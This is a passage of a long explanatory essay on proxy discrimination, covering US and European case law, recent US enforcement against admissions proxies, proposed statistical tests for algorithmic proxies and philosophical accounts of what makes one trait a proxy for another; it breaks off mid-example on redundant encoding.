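Another approach looks at how closely the neutral factor matches the group. A proxy can miss in two directions. It is over-inclusive if it burdens people outside the group, and under-inclusive if some members of the group escape. With S for the protected trait and P for the neutral factor, a perfect fit requires both of these:

Pr(S | P) = 1 (everyone with the factor has the trait)

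Pr(P | S) = 1 (everyone with the trait has the factor)

A factor can predict a trait much better than the trait predicts the factor. In Massachusetts, almost all veterans were men, but a much smaller share of men were veterans. Fagan calls such factors asymmetric substitutes and gives the example of a foreign accent. In a population where only immigrants have one, an accent proves foreign birth, but many people born abroad have no accent.

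The leading modern case on fit is *Pacific Shores Properties v. City of Newport Beach*, which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, decided in 2013. Residents of Newport Beach, California, had campaigned against group homes for people recovering from addiction, which the law treats as a disability. In 2008 the city restricted group living in most residential areas. The ordinance did not single out recovering addicts, and it also burdened some other shared housing. The trial judge dismissed the case because the homes couldn't point to a similar business that the city had treated better.

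The Ninth Circuit revived the lawsuit, reasoning that a city that sets out to burden one group is not excused because it also burdens other people. In a footnote, the court described proxy discrimination as a form of open discrimination, which occurs when neutral criteria are "so closely associated with the disfavored group" that using them amounts to naming the group. Its example, borrowed from an earlier case, was grey hair as a proxy for age. The match is imperfect, since some people go grey at thirty and some pensioners dye their hair, but few people would believe an employer who claimed to object only to the colour.

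Later cases show that a neutral factor need not match the forbidden one exactly. In *Schmitt v. Kaiser Foundation Health Plan of Washington* (2020), the same court considered an insurance plan that covered cochlear implants but no other treatment for hearing loss. The exclusion was over-inclusive, because some people with hearing loss are not disabled, and under-inclusive, because some deaf customers could get implants. The court held that neither mismatch ruled out a claim, and that the fit only had to be close enough to make an inference of discrimination plausible. It found the complaint insufficient as written but allowed the plaintiffs to try again with better facts. The Supreme Court also accepted an imperfect match in *Rice v. Cayetano* (2000), where it treated ancestry as a proxy for race. It struck down a Hawaiian rule that let only descendants of the islands' inhabitants in 1778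 vote for certain officials.

A court may decline to treat a neutral factor as the forbidden one even when everyone it burdens belongs to the same protected group. In *Geduldig v. Aiello* (1974), California's disability insurance excluded normal pregnancy. The exclusion burdened only women, but the Supreme Court did not regard it as a sex classification, because the people who were not pregnant included both men and women. Congress rejected that reasoning for employment in 1978, but the Court relied on it again in *United States v. Skrmetti* (2025), when it upheld Tennessee's restrictions on medical treatment for transgender minors.

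These results are easier to reconcile if fit is mainly evidence of purpose rather than a test in its own right. Newport Beach had a record of public hostility towards the homes, so a loose fit was enough. The Court saw no comparable hostility in *Geduldig*, and even an exact fit in one direction was not enough. If this reading is right, a plaintiff will rarely win an American case with only a statistic showing how well a model's inputs predict race.

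### Europe: a free swim and a high electricity meter

Mr and Mrs James, both 61, went swimming at a council pool in Eastleigh, England. She got in free, but he had to pay 75 pence because the council gave free entry only to people who had reached state pension age, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men. The council wanted to help pensioners and had nothing against men.

In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, still found direct sex discrimination. Mr James could have swum free if he had been a woman, and the council's motive was irrelevant. In the United States, a similar rule might well have survived under *Feeney* if there was no bad motive. The important difference from the veterans' preference is that the pension age itself depended on sex, so a rule based on pension age was also based on sex.

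British courts have since read *James* as requiring "exact correspondence". According to *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024), everyone the criterion disadvantages must have the protected trait, but the criterion need not disadvantage everyone who has it. In *James*, the only people aged 60 to 64 who had to pay to swim were men, and it didn't matter that men of 70 swam free. In the notation above, British law requires Pr(S | P) = 1 but not Pr(P | S) = 1.

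The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) asks whether the criterion and the trait are "inextricably linked", and it applies the idea more loosely. In *Dekker* (1990) it held that refusing to hire a woman because she was pregnant was direct sex discrimination, the opposite of the approach in *Geduldig*. In *WABE* (2021) it held that a ban on all visible religious, political and philosophical signs at work was not direct discrimination, but that a ban on only large, conspicuous signs could be. Weerts and colleagues point out that someone might wear a large sign for political reasons, so the second ban would not be direct discrimination under the British test. The court seems to have cared more that some religions require a head covering.

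The CJEU also limits when a neutral factor counts as the forbidden one. In *Jyske Finans* (2017), a Danish lender asked a car-loan customer for extra identification because he was born in Bosnia. The court found no inseparable link between his country of birth and his ethnic origin, because nobody can assume that a country has only one ethnic group. A European borrower who challenges a lender's use of postcodes as ethnic discrimination would probably face the same difficulty.

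The decision-maker's reasons can sometimes help a claimant. In one district of the Bulgarian town of Dupnitsa, where most residents were Roma, the electricity company CHEZ put its meters on poles six or seven metres above the ground. Elsewhere it put them at about 1.7 metres, where customers could read them. CHEZ said it raised the meters because of tampering and illegal connections. The woman who complained ran a shop in the district and was not Roma.

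The CJEU ruled in 2015 that she could still bring the claim, because she suffered from the same measure as her Roma neighbours. The practice would be direct discrimination if CHEZ had introduced or kept it for reasons related to the ethnic origin of most residents. The court left that question to a Bulgarian judge but listed facts that would point to direct discrimination. CHEZ had said it thought that mainly Roma made the illegal connections, it had given little proof of tampering and relied on common knowledge, and it had raised the meters of everyone in the district, including people who had never touched theirs. If the reasons were unrelated to ethnicity, the practice might still be indirect discrimination unless CHEZ had no less insulting way to prevent theft.

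Location was therefore enough in *CHEZ*, although it was not inseparable from ethnicity, because there was also evidence about the company's thinking. Weerts and colleagues put such cases in a separate category, subjective discrimination, and leave them out of their proposal for algorithms. Judges have decided these cases by intuition about human minds and have produced no test that one could apply to a machine.

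### Proxy capacity and proxy use

For algorithms, Weerts and colleagues propose splitting the question into *proxy capacity* and *proxy use*, terms they borrow from the computer scientist Michael Tschantz. Proxy capacity, a term Sharma also uses, is how well a factor or combination of factors reveals the protected trait. Proxy use is that factor's influence on the model's output. Weerts and colleagues argue that a claimant alleging inseparable proxies in Europe must show both.

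The distinction matters because many kinds of data can predict a protected trait. A set of face photographs contains enough information to predict skin colour, but a model trained on them might not use that information to anyone's disadvantage. For direct discrimination, Weerts and colleagues also read the European cases as requiring a deterministic link rather than just a correlation, meaning that the person would not have met the criterion but for the trait. They acknowledge that no court has said this explicitly.

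They demonstrate a capacity check on the Adult dataset, which contains 48,842 records from the 1994 US census. First they compute mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, here on a scale from 0 to 1. The highest score is only 0.271, between sex and a person's relationship to the householder. Then they look at the individual categories:

| Relationship | Female | Male |
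|---|---|---|
| Husband | 1 | 19,715 |
| Wife | 2,328 | 3 |
| Not in family | 5,870 | 6,713 |
| Own child | 3,376 | 4,205 |

"Husband" and "wife" reveal sex almost perfectly, and together they cover about 45% of the records. This isn't visible in the overall score because the other categories reveal much less about sex. The best proxy candidate for race is native country, which scores only 0.094. All 23 people from Laos identified as Asian or Pacific Islander, but 23 is a small sample, and after *Jyske Finans* a court would be unlikely to accept the link between native country and race.

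Proxies that combine several factors are harder to detect. Suppose a school admitted only boys until a certain year. Having attended it doesn't reveal someone's sex, and neither does being over fifty, but the two together do. To find such cases, Weerts and colleagues suggest training a second model to predict the protected trait from the deployed model's inputs. The second model should be of the same type as the deployed one so that it can detect the same kinds of pattern. However, a search of thousands of combinations will find some that match a group by chance.

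One can test whether a scoring system used a factor by changing that factor for a particular person, keeping everything else the same, and checking whether the score changes. If an applicant's CV scores higher without the word "women's", that is good evidence that the system used the word. The test works for a single column of data but much less well for a photograph or a writing style, where it is unclear exactly which features to change. The legal threshold is also vague. The proxy must have significantly influenced the bad outcome, but it need not be the main cause.

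Weerts and colleagues warn that a model can pass both tests and still discriminate. They intend the framework for finding warning signs and helping claimants, and worry that companies will use it to certify that their models don't discriminate.

### The proxy argument changes sides

Until recently, most people who complained about racial proxies in the United States wanted more done about racial inequality. Opponents of affirmative action now make the same complaint.

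In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court ended the consideration of race in admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. Universities may still credit an applicant for courage or another quality she showed in dealing with racism. But the Court warned, quoting an 1867 case, that "what cannot be done directly cannot be done indirectly".

Commentators disagree about whether a university may choose a race-neutral factor because it expects the factor to bring in more Black students. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Urgent Call to Action* (2026) argues that much is still lawful, quoting Justice Brett Kavanaugh's statement that universities can address past discrimination in ways "that do not involve classification by race". The Washington Examiner's opinion piece *The fight to end racial discrimination in college admissions* (2026)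 welcomes federal warnings against using proxies to get around the ruling.

Two appeals courts have sided with schools. One case concerned Thomas Jefferson High School in Virginia, which dropped its entrance exam in 2020 and reserved places for the top 1.5% of pupils at each local middle school. Asian American students' share of offers fell from 73% to 54%. The Fourth Circuit upheld the policy in 2023, partly because that was still above their share of applications, about 49%. The other court upheld a Boston policy that allotted places at selective schools by grades and postcode. The Supreme Court declined to hear either case. Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito dissented both times, and Justice Neil Gorsuch indicated that he probably agreed with them, according to Jenner & Block's *US Department of Education Issues Dear Colleague Letter*.

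The disagreement is about how to apply *Feeney*. When the number of places is fixed, more offers to one group mean fewer to others. The majority in the Harvard case relied on this to hold that a preference for some races is a penalty for the rest. If the same reasoning applies to neutral criteria, a school that changes its rules to admit more Black students acts "because of" the loss to others. If it doesn't, the school acts only "in spite of" that loss, as Massachusetts did with the harm to women. The second reading fits *Feeney* better, but anyone who thinks Massachusetts should have lost will find it uncomfortable.

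### The 2025 memorandum and what has happened since

On July 29, 2025, Attorney General Pamela Bondi took the stricter view in a memorandum to federal agencies, the Justice Department's *Guidance for Recipients of Federal Funding Regarding Unlawful Discrimination* (2025). It covers organisations that intentionally use neutral criteria as substitutes for a protected trait. Under it, such criteria become legally problematic if the organisation chose them because they correlate with the trait, or to help or harm people who have it. Examples include requirements of "cultural competence", recruiting in places chosen mainly for their racial make-up, and essays about overcoming obstacles when graders favour experiences tied to race. The essay example comes close to what the Supreme Court expressly permitted.

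The wording covers both favourable and unfavourable treatment. It would apply to a bank that avoids a postcode because its residents are Black and to a college that recruits there for the same reason.

The memorandum also advises organisations to check neutral criteria for proxy effects before adopting them and to write down legitimate reasons for any that may correlate with a protected trait. The accompanying press release, Justice Department (2025), describes these practices as non-binding but mentions the risk of losing federal grants. The advice is in tension with the administration's campaign against disparate-impact liability, because an organisation can hardly check for proxy effects without finding out how its criteria affect each group. An opponent may then cite that knowledge as evidence of intent.

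Agencies have since pursued the theory aggressively, mostly outside court. In August 2026 the Justice Department accused Duke University's law school of using essays and first-generation college status as stand-ins for race, according to the Associated Press' *Justice Department says Duke Law School illegally considered race in admissions* (2026). The department had already made findings against the medical schools at Yale and UCLA, and was investigating fifteen more. Jenner & Block's *Back to School* reports that the department treats signs of low socioeconomic status as unlawful proxies in its findings letters. The firm also expects a new federal rule to effectively make the 2025 guidance binding.

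On October 1 the department made a similar finding against UCLA's law school. Justice Department (2026) alleges that the school designed its essay prompts to elicit applicants' race and that staff told prospective applicants how to reveal it. The department also points out that UCLA rejected white and Asian applicants who had the same scores on the LSAT, the law school entrance test, as Black and Hispanic applicants it admitted. By itself this shows little, because any school that considers more than a test score will reject some applicants and admit others with the same score. The department also reports that in 2024 and 2025, 90% of the admitted white applicants scored at least as high as the median admitted Black applicant. That gap is large, but it does not show that the essays caused it. In the terms of Weerts and colleagues, the department has good evidence of capacity but weaker evidence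 of use.

These findings are accusations, not judgments. Liebert Cassidy Whitmore's *Internal Admissions Materials and Applicant Data* makes the point about the Duke letter, while warning schools that neutral criteria can still carry legal risk. Courts have so far decided the surrounding disputes on other grounds:

- In February 2025 the Education Department had described dropping standardised tests to increase diversity as using a proxy for race. A federal judge in Maryland blocked the letter, writing that it made educators fear punishment for lawful speech. The government dropped its appeal in January 2026, according to Bond, Schoeneck & King's *Trump Administration Drops Appeal to Defend Dear Colleague Letter on DEI* (2026).
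- On November 2, 2026, a judge dismissed the Justice Department's suit for Harvard's admissions records because the department had skipped required steps before suing. The judge did not decide whether Harvard had discriminated, and the department can refile, as reported by Rahman (2026), in *Trump suffers another legal setback in escalating Harvard battle*.

The administration is still pressing schools. In September the Treasury proposed ending the tax exemption of private schools that help students on the basis of race, and its secretary said renaming a racial preference would not save it, according to *Trump administration pushes to remove tax exemption for private colleges* (Binkley, 2026). The Justice and Education Departments have also withdrawn seven older civil-rights documents, including advice to colleges on admissions, according to *Justice, Education Departments Withdraw Seven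 Civil Rights Guidance Documents* (The EDU Ledger, 2026). No court appears to have ruled yet on whether the memorandum's account of proxies is correct.

### A cap on proxy power

Fagan would replace much of the argument about motives with measurement. In his first example, a bank is barred from considering marital status, but its model predicts default perfectly from two seemingly neutral variables, a recent change of surname and the number of joint bank accounts. When a statistician adds marital status to the model, the two variables stop contributing anything, which shows that they predicted default only because they revealed who was divorced.

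His proposal has three parts. First, the law should treat knowingly using a perfect or nearly perfect substitute for a protected trait as using the trait itself. Second, when two models achieve a lawful goal equally well, the decision-maker should use the one with less "proxy power", the degree to which the protected trait indirectly explains the outcome. Third, because small differences in proxy power may be measurement error, regulators could set a cap and let a decision-maker stop searching for better models once its model is under the cap.

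His illustrative cap is 5%. It relies on R-squared, the share of the variation in an outcome that a model explains. One measures R-squared for the model without race, then adds race and measures it again:

proxy power = R² with race − R² without race

If the cap is 5 percentage points and a college's two models gain 4 and 6 points, only the first is under the cap. If both gained less than 5, the difference between them would have no legal effect.

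A numerical cap would be easy to enforce, and companies would know when they had done enough. It would also apply regardless of intent, which avoids the main weakness of *Feeney* for models. But this formula misses perfect proxies, because it measures what race adds to the model, and race adds nothing if the model already contains a perfect proxy. In Fagan's own bank example, R-squared is 100% with or without marital status, so the measured proxy power is zero.

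The same problem arises with imperfect proxies, where a stronger proxy still gets a better score. Suppose race alone explains 20% of the variation in repayment, and a model uses a single variable that predicts repayment only through its correlation with race. If that correlation is 0.9, the model explains 0.9² × 20% = 16.2% of the variation. Adding race raises this to 20%, a gain of 3.8 points, and the model passes. If the correlation is 0.5, the model explains only 5%, so adding race produces a gain of 15 points and the model fails.

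Fagan cautions that the R-squared method can mislead and needs careful analysis. He describes another measure, which multiplies each variable's correlation with race by that variable's importance to the prediction and adds the results. This measure at least rises as the proxy gets stronger, though he warns that it can be inaccurate too. A cap may still be workable, but a regulator would need a different formula.

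Comparing models would still require a measurable goal, such as loan repayment. Harvard's stated aim of training future leaders is not easy to measure. Someone would also have to search for the better model. Fagan would leave that to plaintiffs, if they get access to the data, because a defendant has little reason to search hard.

### The tests compared

| Test | Question | Evidence that meets it | What it misses |
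|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion (*Guinn*, *Lane*) | Does the factor have any purpose except to reach the forbidden group? | A criterion that makes no sense otherwise, or a history of earlier attempts | Factors with a real use as well, such as postcode |
| Intent (*Feeney*) | Did someone choose the rule because of its effect on the group? | Statements, timing, an unexplained choice of criteria | Effects that people foresaw but did not want, and proxies that a fitting procedure selected |
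| Assumed correlation (*Hazen Paper*) | Did the decision-maker use the factor as a sign of the trait? | Proof of that assumption | Correlations that a model uses without anyone assuming them |
| Fit (*Pacific Shores*) | Does the factor match the group closely enough to suggest discrimination? | Few errors in either direction, preferably with signs of hostility | Weak proxies that do harm in combination; courts have set no threshold |
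| Exact correspondence (*James*) | Does everyone who loses out have the trait? | A rule that itself depends on the trait, such as an unequal pension age | Any proxy that also burdens some outsiders |
| Inseparability (*Dekker*, *WABE*) | Would the person have met the criterion but for the trait? | A biological, legal or religious link | Ordinary statistical links, such as birthplace and ethnicity |
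| Reasons (*CHEZ*) | Did the group's ethnicity influence the decision? | Stereotyped explanations, blanket treatment, thin proof of the stated reason | Decisions in which no person had such a reason |
| Capacity and use (Weerts and colleagues) | Can the inputs reveal the trait, and do they worsen the person's result? | Predicting the trait from the inputs, then changing the proxy and rescoring | Complex proxies that nobody can isolate or alter |
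| 2025 memorandum | Did an organisation pick a neutral criterion because it tracks a protected trait? | Internal documents, essay prompts, gaps in test scores | Unintended proxies |
| Proxy cap (Fagan) | How much of the outcome does the trait indirectly explain? | A figure above the cap, or an equally good model with a lower one | Strong proxies, if the R-squared formula is used; goals that nobody can measure |

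## What makes one trait a proxy for another?

The legal tests for proxies conflict partly because judges start from different ideas of what a proxy is. *The Hard Proxy Problem* (Johnson, 2024) argues that anyone who wants to deal with proxies must settle this question first. If a regulator bans postcode from a lending model, the model will use another factor that correlates with race slightly less well. To decide how many of these factors to ban, the regulator needs to know which of them count as proxies, and why. Johnson calls this the hard proxy problem.

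The legal scholar Deborah Hellman sorts the existing answers into three families: statistical, historical and intentional. Hellman (2025), in *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard*, tries them on two examples. In one, a life insurer may not use genetic information, but its pricing model takes account of whether an applicant belongs to a Facebook support group for people with a particular genetic disease. The other is the familiar race-blind bank whose model predicts repayment from postcode, and so turns away a disproportionate number of Black and Latino borrowers. Suppose that nobody at either company intended the result. (S is again the forbidden trait, P the possible stand-in and T the outcome that the model predicts.)

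### The statistical account

The insurance example comes from Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*. For them, a correlation between P and S isn't enough. P has to be useful because of its link with S, and the way to check is to hold S fixed and see whether P still predicts T. If P works entirely through S, it adds nothing for someone who already knows S:

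Pr(T | P, S) = Pr(T | S)

Suppose that 6% of people with a genetic variant make a claim during the policy period, compared with 2% of everyone else, and that 60% of the group's members carry the variant, compared with 1% of non-members. Members then claim at a rate of 4.4% and non-members at about 2%, so the model learns to charge members more. Among carriers, however, members and non-members both claim at 6%, so an insurer that knew who carried the variant would not predict claims any better by also knowing who belonged to the group.

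The same check can show that a factor is not a proxy. In Prince and Schwarcz's version, the group campaigns for African Americans to have better access to tests for BRCA variants, which strongly predict certain cancers. The higher premiums would probably fall disproportionately on Black customers. But Prince and Schwarcz argue that membership would probably not be a proxy for race, because it would predict claims equally well among people of the same race. Their argument assumes that factors such as income explain any racial gap in life expectancy.

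Postcode is harder to classify. In the redlining example, 80 of the 100 northern applicants and 10 of the 100 southern ones were Black. Suppose Black borrowers default at 12% in the north and 6% in the south, and white borrowers at 10% and 5%. The overall default rates are then 11.6% and 5.1%, a gap of 6.5 points. The gap is still 6 points among Black borrowers and 5 among white borrowers. Hellman expects that real postcodes also predict default among borrowers of the same race, because they track income and wealth too, and concludes that postcode is not a proxy for race on this account.

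Her conclusion depends on a strict reading, in which P must predict T *only* through S. Prince and Schwarcz's own definition requires only that P's usefulness derive "at least in part" from the disproportionate harm to the group, so under it the rest of the gap might be enough to make postcode a proxy. But they also ask whether other, permitted data could capture the same information more directly. If a bank recorded applicants' wealth, the rest of the gap might disappear.

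### The historical account

On Johnson's theory, a trait P is a proxy for a trait S when discrimination against people with S began the chain of causes that explains which people have P. She thinks statistical correlation is not what makes P a proxy. Postcode easily qualifies as a proxy for race, given the history of redlining.

The subtitle of Johnson's paper, "Proxies aren't intentional, they're intentional", uses the word in two senses. In ordinary speech, "intentional" means deliberate. In the philosophy of mind, a mental state is intentional if it is about something, as a memory of Paris is about Paris. Johnson claims that a proxy can be about race even if nobody meant it to be. York University's *Cognitive Science Speaker Series talk examines 'The Proxy Problem' in machine learning* describes an earlier version of the claim, which drew on anti-individualism, the view that what a thought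 represents depends partly on things outside the thinker.

Names offer a rough parallel. A child who knows nothing about Aristotle can still ask who he was, because the name reached her through a chain of speakers going back to him. Similarly, a model with no racial data can use postcode as a proxy for race because of how neighbourhoods came to have their present racial makeup.

Johnson's theory doesn't require P and S to be correlated now, which leads to some odd results. For example, a redlined district might have since gentrified, so that its residents now match the racial mix of the city. A lending model might still score the district lower because decades without investment left it with bad drains. On Johnson's theory, the district could still be a proxy for race, even though most of the borrowers harmed now might be white newcomers. The theory fits Oklahoma's list of 1914 voters better,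 because the problem there was the list's origin.

A more serious difficulty is that past discrimination helps to explain so many differences between groups. Hellman notes that income is a proxy for race on the historical account, because discrimination affected who earns what. A bank could then hardly consider whether an applicant can afford a loan without deciding on the basis of race. Membership in the support group, by contrast, probably isn't a proxy on this account, because people with a genetic disease in the family would find comfort in such a group even in a society that had never discriminated against them.

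### The intentional account

On the intentional account, P is a proxy only if someone picks it in order to reach people with S, which is how Hellman reads *Feeney*. This account can usefully distinguish between two uses of the same factor. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, mentions willingness to gather shopping carts as a possible proxy for low healthcare costs, since good health makes both more likely. The paper uses the example for a different purpose, but suppose one shop asks applicants about carts to avoid hiring people with expensive illnesses, and another asks because it has carts to gather. The correlation with health is the same in both shops, but only the first uses the question as a stand-in for health.

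The drawback, as Hellman points out, is that almost nothing models do would count, which is also the problem with applying *Feeney* to them. This has practical consequences. Swisher's *Classifying and Countering AI Proxy Discrimination* describes the case of Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, who applied for more than a hundred jobs with employers that used Workday's screening software and was rejected for all of them. The court dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination because, according to Swisher, an algorithm has no intent. His disparate-impact claims were still pending when Swisher's essay appeared.

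| Account | Is the support group a proxy for genetic risk? | Is postcode a proxy for race? |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical (Prince and Schwarcz) | Yes | No, if P must work only through S; possibly, if "in part" is enough |
| Historical (Johnson) | Probably not | Yes |
| Intentional | No | No |

Many people would call both factors proxies, but none of the three accounts clearly implies that both are. If satisfying any one of the accounts were enough to make a factor a proxy, both would count, but income would also count as a proxy for race.

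### Seven relationships and no definition

Tschantz surveyed how computer scientists and lawyers use the term and found seven relationships that recur in their definitions, beginning with the familiar capacity and use. With his letters changed to match the ones here, they are:

- **Capacity:** P reveals S.
- **Use:** P affects the model's decisions.
- **Omission:** the model doesn't use S itself.
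- **Impact:** the decisions end up correlated with S.
- **Consequence:** the use of P causes that correlation.
- **Capacity-induced use:** the model uses P because P reveals S.
- **Substitution:** the model uses P because it isn't using S.

Use and impact can occur without consequence. A bank's model might use postcode and also turn away more Black applicants, while the whole disparity comes from some other variable. Tschantz classifies Prince and Schwarcz's definition as capacity-induced use, which can occur without substitution. For example, some fitting methods give weight to every variable that helps prediction, so a model might use postcode because it reveals race and still use it after the bank adds race to the data.

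Even capacity, the simplest of the seven, has no single measure. Tschantz imagines a correlation between P and S that is absent worldwide, strong in the United States, absent in Georgia and strong in Atlanta. If a company sells its hiring software everywhere but most of its customers are in Atlanta, someone has to decide which population to use when measuring the correlation.

A strong correlation also doesn't always make one trait a proxy for another. The sickle-cell allele correlates with race, but a clinic that tests for it to predict sickle-cell anaemia isn't using it as a proxy for race in any troubling sense. Similarly, the locker room a gym customer uses reveals their sex almost perfectly. But if a taxi app uses the locker room to guess which exit the customer will leave by, the guess has little to do with sex.

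These examples are a problem for the purely statistical test that Swisher proposes for courts. Courts would presume that a model's classifications were discriminatory if they shared more than a set amount of mutual information with a protected trait. The threshold would work like the four-fifths rule, and the person suing would not have to find the responsible variable among hundreds. But a medical prediction and a credit score that reveal race to the same degree would get the same result. Because this is only a presumption, the clinic could probably defend its prediction, but it would have to rely on something other than the statistic.

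Prince and Schwarcz's check works better for sickle-cell anaemia, because the test still predicts the disease among people of the same race. The check is unreliable when P and S predict T equally well. Suppose both match T exactly and an auditor uses ridge regression, a common fitting method that spreads weight across overlapping variables. Each variable gets a weight of about 1 on its own and about 0.5 when both are included. An auditor who starts with P and then adds S sees P's weight halve and concludes that P was a proxy for S, while an auditor who starts with S concludes the opposite. Deciding which is right requires knowledge from outside the data.

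Tschantz finds no combination of the seven relationships that is clearly both necessary and sufficient. He regards proxy discrimination as a cluster of related concerns, and he thinks the term fits better when more of the relationships hold and when each is stronger. He also doubts that researchers should try to define it precisely and eliminate it, because a narrow definition would leave out much of what people mean by the term and a broad one would rule out almost all classification.

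### Does any property make a variable racial?

*The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* goes further and argues that no formal property makes a variable a proxy for race, and that deciding whether it is one is always normative and political. It begins with the case of Bhagat Singh Thind, an immigrant from India. US law then limited naturalisation to white people and people of African birth or descent. An Oregon court ruled in 1920 that Thind could become a citizen. The government appealed, and the appeals court asked the Supreme Court whether a "high-caste Hindu, of full Indian blood", born in Amritsar, was white. The Supreme Court ruled that he was not, treating the matter as common knowledge.

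The judges used Thind's caste, religion, ancestry and birthplace to decide what his race was, and had no separate record of his race to compare them with. The article concludes that such variables partly constitute race, which is a problem for any method meant to remove the racial component from a model's inputs. Checking the model's outcomes instead doesn't avoid the problem, because someone must still decide how large a difference between groups is acceptable. The article's main concern is that programmers now make these decisions with little legal guidance, and may create new classes of people for institutions to treat worse.

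Tschantz's technical survey supports part of this argument, since somebody has to choose the population, the measure and the cut-off. But measurement is still useful. Once a court has decided that the relevant question is whether postcode predicts default beyond what income and wealth predict, an analyst can use data to answer it. A bank can also measure how often it rejects people who identify as Black, even though racial categories have a political history.

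### Hellman's answer: treat P as if it were S

Hellman thinks the three accounts compete only because people use "proxy" in two senses, one descriptive and one normative. She accepts all three accounts in the descriptive sense. Someone who agrees with the result in *Feeney* can admit that veteran status is a descriptive proxy for sex, since nearly all veterans were men. In the normative sense, to call P a proxy for S is to say that P should be treated as if it were S.

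Using P may sometimes be justified, but a decision-maker who uses it has to meet the same heavy burden as one who uses S. A descriptive link doesn't establish the normative conclusion, which needs its own argument.

According to Hellman, that argument depends on the practice in question. Suppose a club lets members who can't attend a meeting appoint someone to vote for them. Sarah signs a form appointing Paul, and Paul is her proxy whether or not they have anything in common. If the rules instead let the club's president choose Sarah's stand-in, the club might call the stand-in a proxy, but the stand-in shouldn't count as one, because a vote is supposed to exercise the voter's own autonomy.

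For discrimination, the answer depends on two disputed questions. One is what it means to treat someone worse "because of" a trait. Hellman imagines an employer, Jack, who sincerely rejects race as a reason but unconsciously rates a Black applicant, Jamal, as less qualified. If discrimination depends on the reasons a person consciously acts on, Jack hasn't discriminated by race, and only the intentional account of proxies can be right. If it depends on what caused his decision, he has, and all three accounts remain possible. Hellman prefers the causal view, so she thinks a model can use proxies without anyone intending it.

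The other question is why the law restricts S at all. (For dangerous knowledge the answer is easier: to prevent harm.) Hellman's answer is that treating people differently by race or sex is especially likely to demean them. P is therefore a normative proxy if using it expresses much the same thing as using S, which leads her to these verdicts:

- A hiring model that marks down graduates of Wellesley, a women's college, uses a proxy for sex, because excluding them expresses much the same thing as excluding women.
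- Postcode is plausibly a proxy for race, but a closer case. What matters is that people associate lending by neighbourhood with race, and not the history as such.
- First-generation college status is not a proxy for race, even if a college favours it in order to admit more Black and Latino students, because it doesn't have the same power to demean. The Justice Department's 2025 memorandum points the other way.

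Her approach has the benefit of avoiding some arguments about where a protected trait ends. If an employer refuses to hire wheelchair users, a court needn't decide whether using a wheelchair is part of a disability or only a sign of one, since either way it should treat the refusal as disability discrimination.

### Is there a fact of the matter?

Johnson thinks one descriptive account, her own, is correct, and defends it partly by appeal to cases that seem "morally dubious". She assumes that such a case must involve a significant explanatory link to the protected group. Hellman objects that intuitions about these cases may concern whether P should be treated as if it were S, in which case Johnson has been describing a normative proxy.

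Johnson could reply that moral discomfort is only evidence of a link. That is fair, but such evidence is useful only if we can sometimes check for the link by other means. The support group is a problem for this reply because charging its members more seems dubious even though the historical link is missing. Johnson could still condemn the insurer on other grounds, since she counts an algorithm's decisions as ordinary discrimination if the algorithm explicitly represents the forbidden trait. That might cover a complex model that infers who carries the variant, but probably not a simple one that just adds a charge for group membership.

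Hellman's approach also creates a problem for courts. If calling P a proxy just means that P should be treated like S, a court can't give "it's a proxy" as its reason for treating P like S. The reason has to come from a theory of why discrimination is wrong, and judges disagree about that. Davies and Douglas (2020) make a similar point about criminal sentencing in *Learning to Discriminate*, arguing that whether it is wrong to use a perfect proxy for race depends on what makes racial discrimination wrong.

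Her own theory also seems to permit the proxies that are hardest to find. If a model reconstructs race from three hundred variables and nobody notices, it is unclear what the decision expresses, or to whom. Tschantz reports a related argument by Alexander and Cole, who hesitate to condemn proxy discrimination while it remains hidden because it can't reinforce hostile attitudes, though they add that somebody is likely to discover it eventually.

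One can keep Hellman's method but give a different reason for protecting the trait. Prince and Schwarcz discuss several aims of discrimination law, including sharing risk, undoing the effects of past discrimination, and making sure people aren't afraid to do socially valuable things. If the law protects genetic information so that people will take genetic tests and seek support without fear of higher premiums, an insurer that penalises members of a support group defeats that purpose, however well hidden its model is. If the law protects race in lending partly to undo the effects of past exclusion, the case for treating postcode like race is stronger than under Hellman's own theory. But the same reasoning applies to income, which lenders can hardly do without, so in practice the dispute would be about whether the lender can justify using it.

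## Does leaving out the protected trait stop a model from using it?

Lenders usually begin by deleting the protected trait from their data. Bartlett, Nyarko and Goel (2025) note in *A Profit-Based Measure of Lending Discrimination* that the resulting algorithms can still inadvertently favour certain groups. A model can usually infer the trait from a large collection of personal data, so whether it uses the trait depends largely on whether the trait helps predict the target.

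### Redundant encoding

In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) list redundant encoding, where other data reveal the omitted trait, among the discriminatory practices they want to prevent. They describe redlining as a well-known example of redundant encoding, and they say it defeats "fairness through blindness", their name for fairness through unawareness.

Dwork and colleagues give the example of a gay man's Facebook profile. Deleting the fields for his sex and the sex he is interested in almost certainly doesn't hide that he is gay, because an informal study found that the sexual preferences of a man's male friends could predict his own. Dwork and colleagues describe group membership as embedded "holographically" in months or years of online activity. Each fragment of a hologram contains a version of the whole picture, so cutting pieces off doesn't remove any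 particular part of it. They add that the user, the advertising network and the advertiser may all be unaware of the encoding.

The "awareness" in the title refers to Dwork and colleagues' own proposal, which starts with a measure of how similar any two people are for the task at hand, such as repaying a loan. A fair classifier must treat similar people similarly. If d(x, y) is the distance between two people, and M(x) gives x's chances of each outcome, then M(x) and M(y) may differ by at most d(x, y). Two equally creditworthy people would then have nearly the same chance of a loan, whatever their browsing histories revealed. Dwork and colleagues admit that justifying such a measure is one of the hardest parts of their scheme. They imagine that a regulator might impose one or a civil rights organisation might propose one.

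### Twenty-five weak clues

Suppose a lender's file contains 25 yes-or-no items, and each correctly indicates which of two equal-sized groups an applicant belongs to 70% of the time. Each item would score only about 0.12 on the 0-to-1 scale that Weerts and colleagues used for the census data. Someone who reviewed the items one at a time, as HUD's abandoned defence for algorithms would have allowed, might well approve all 25.

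Now treat each item as a vote and go with the majority. The vote is right if at least 13 of the 25 items are right:

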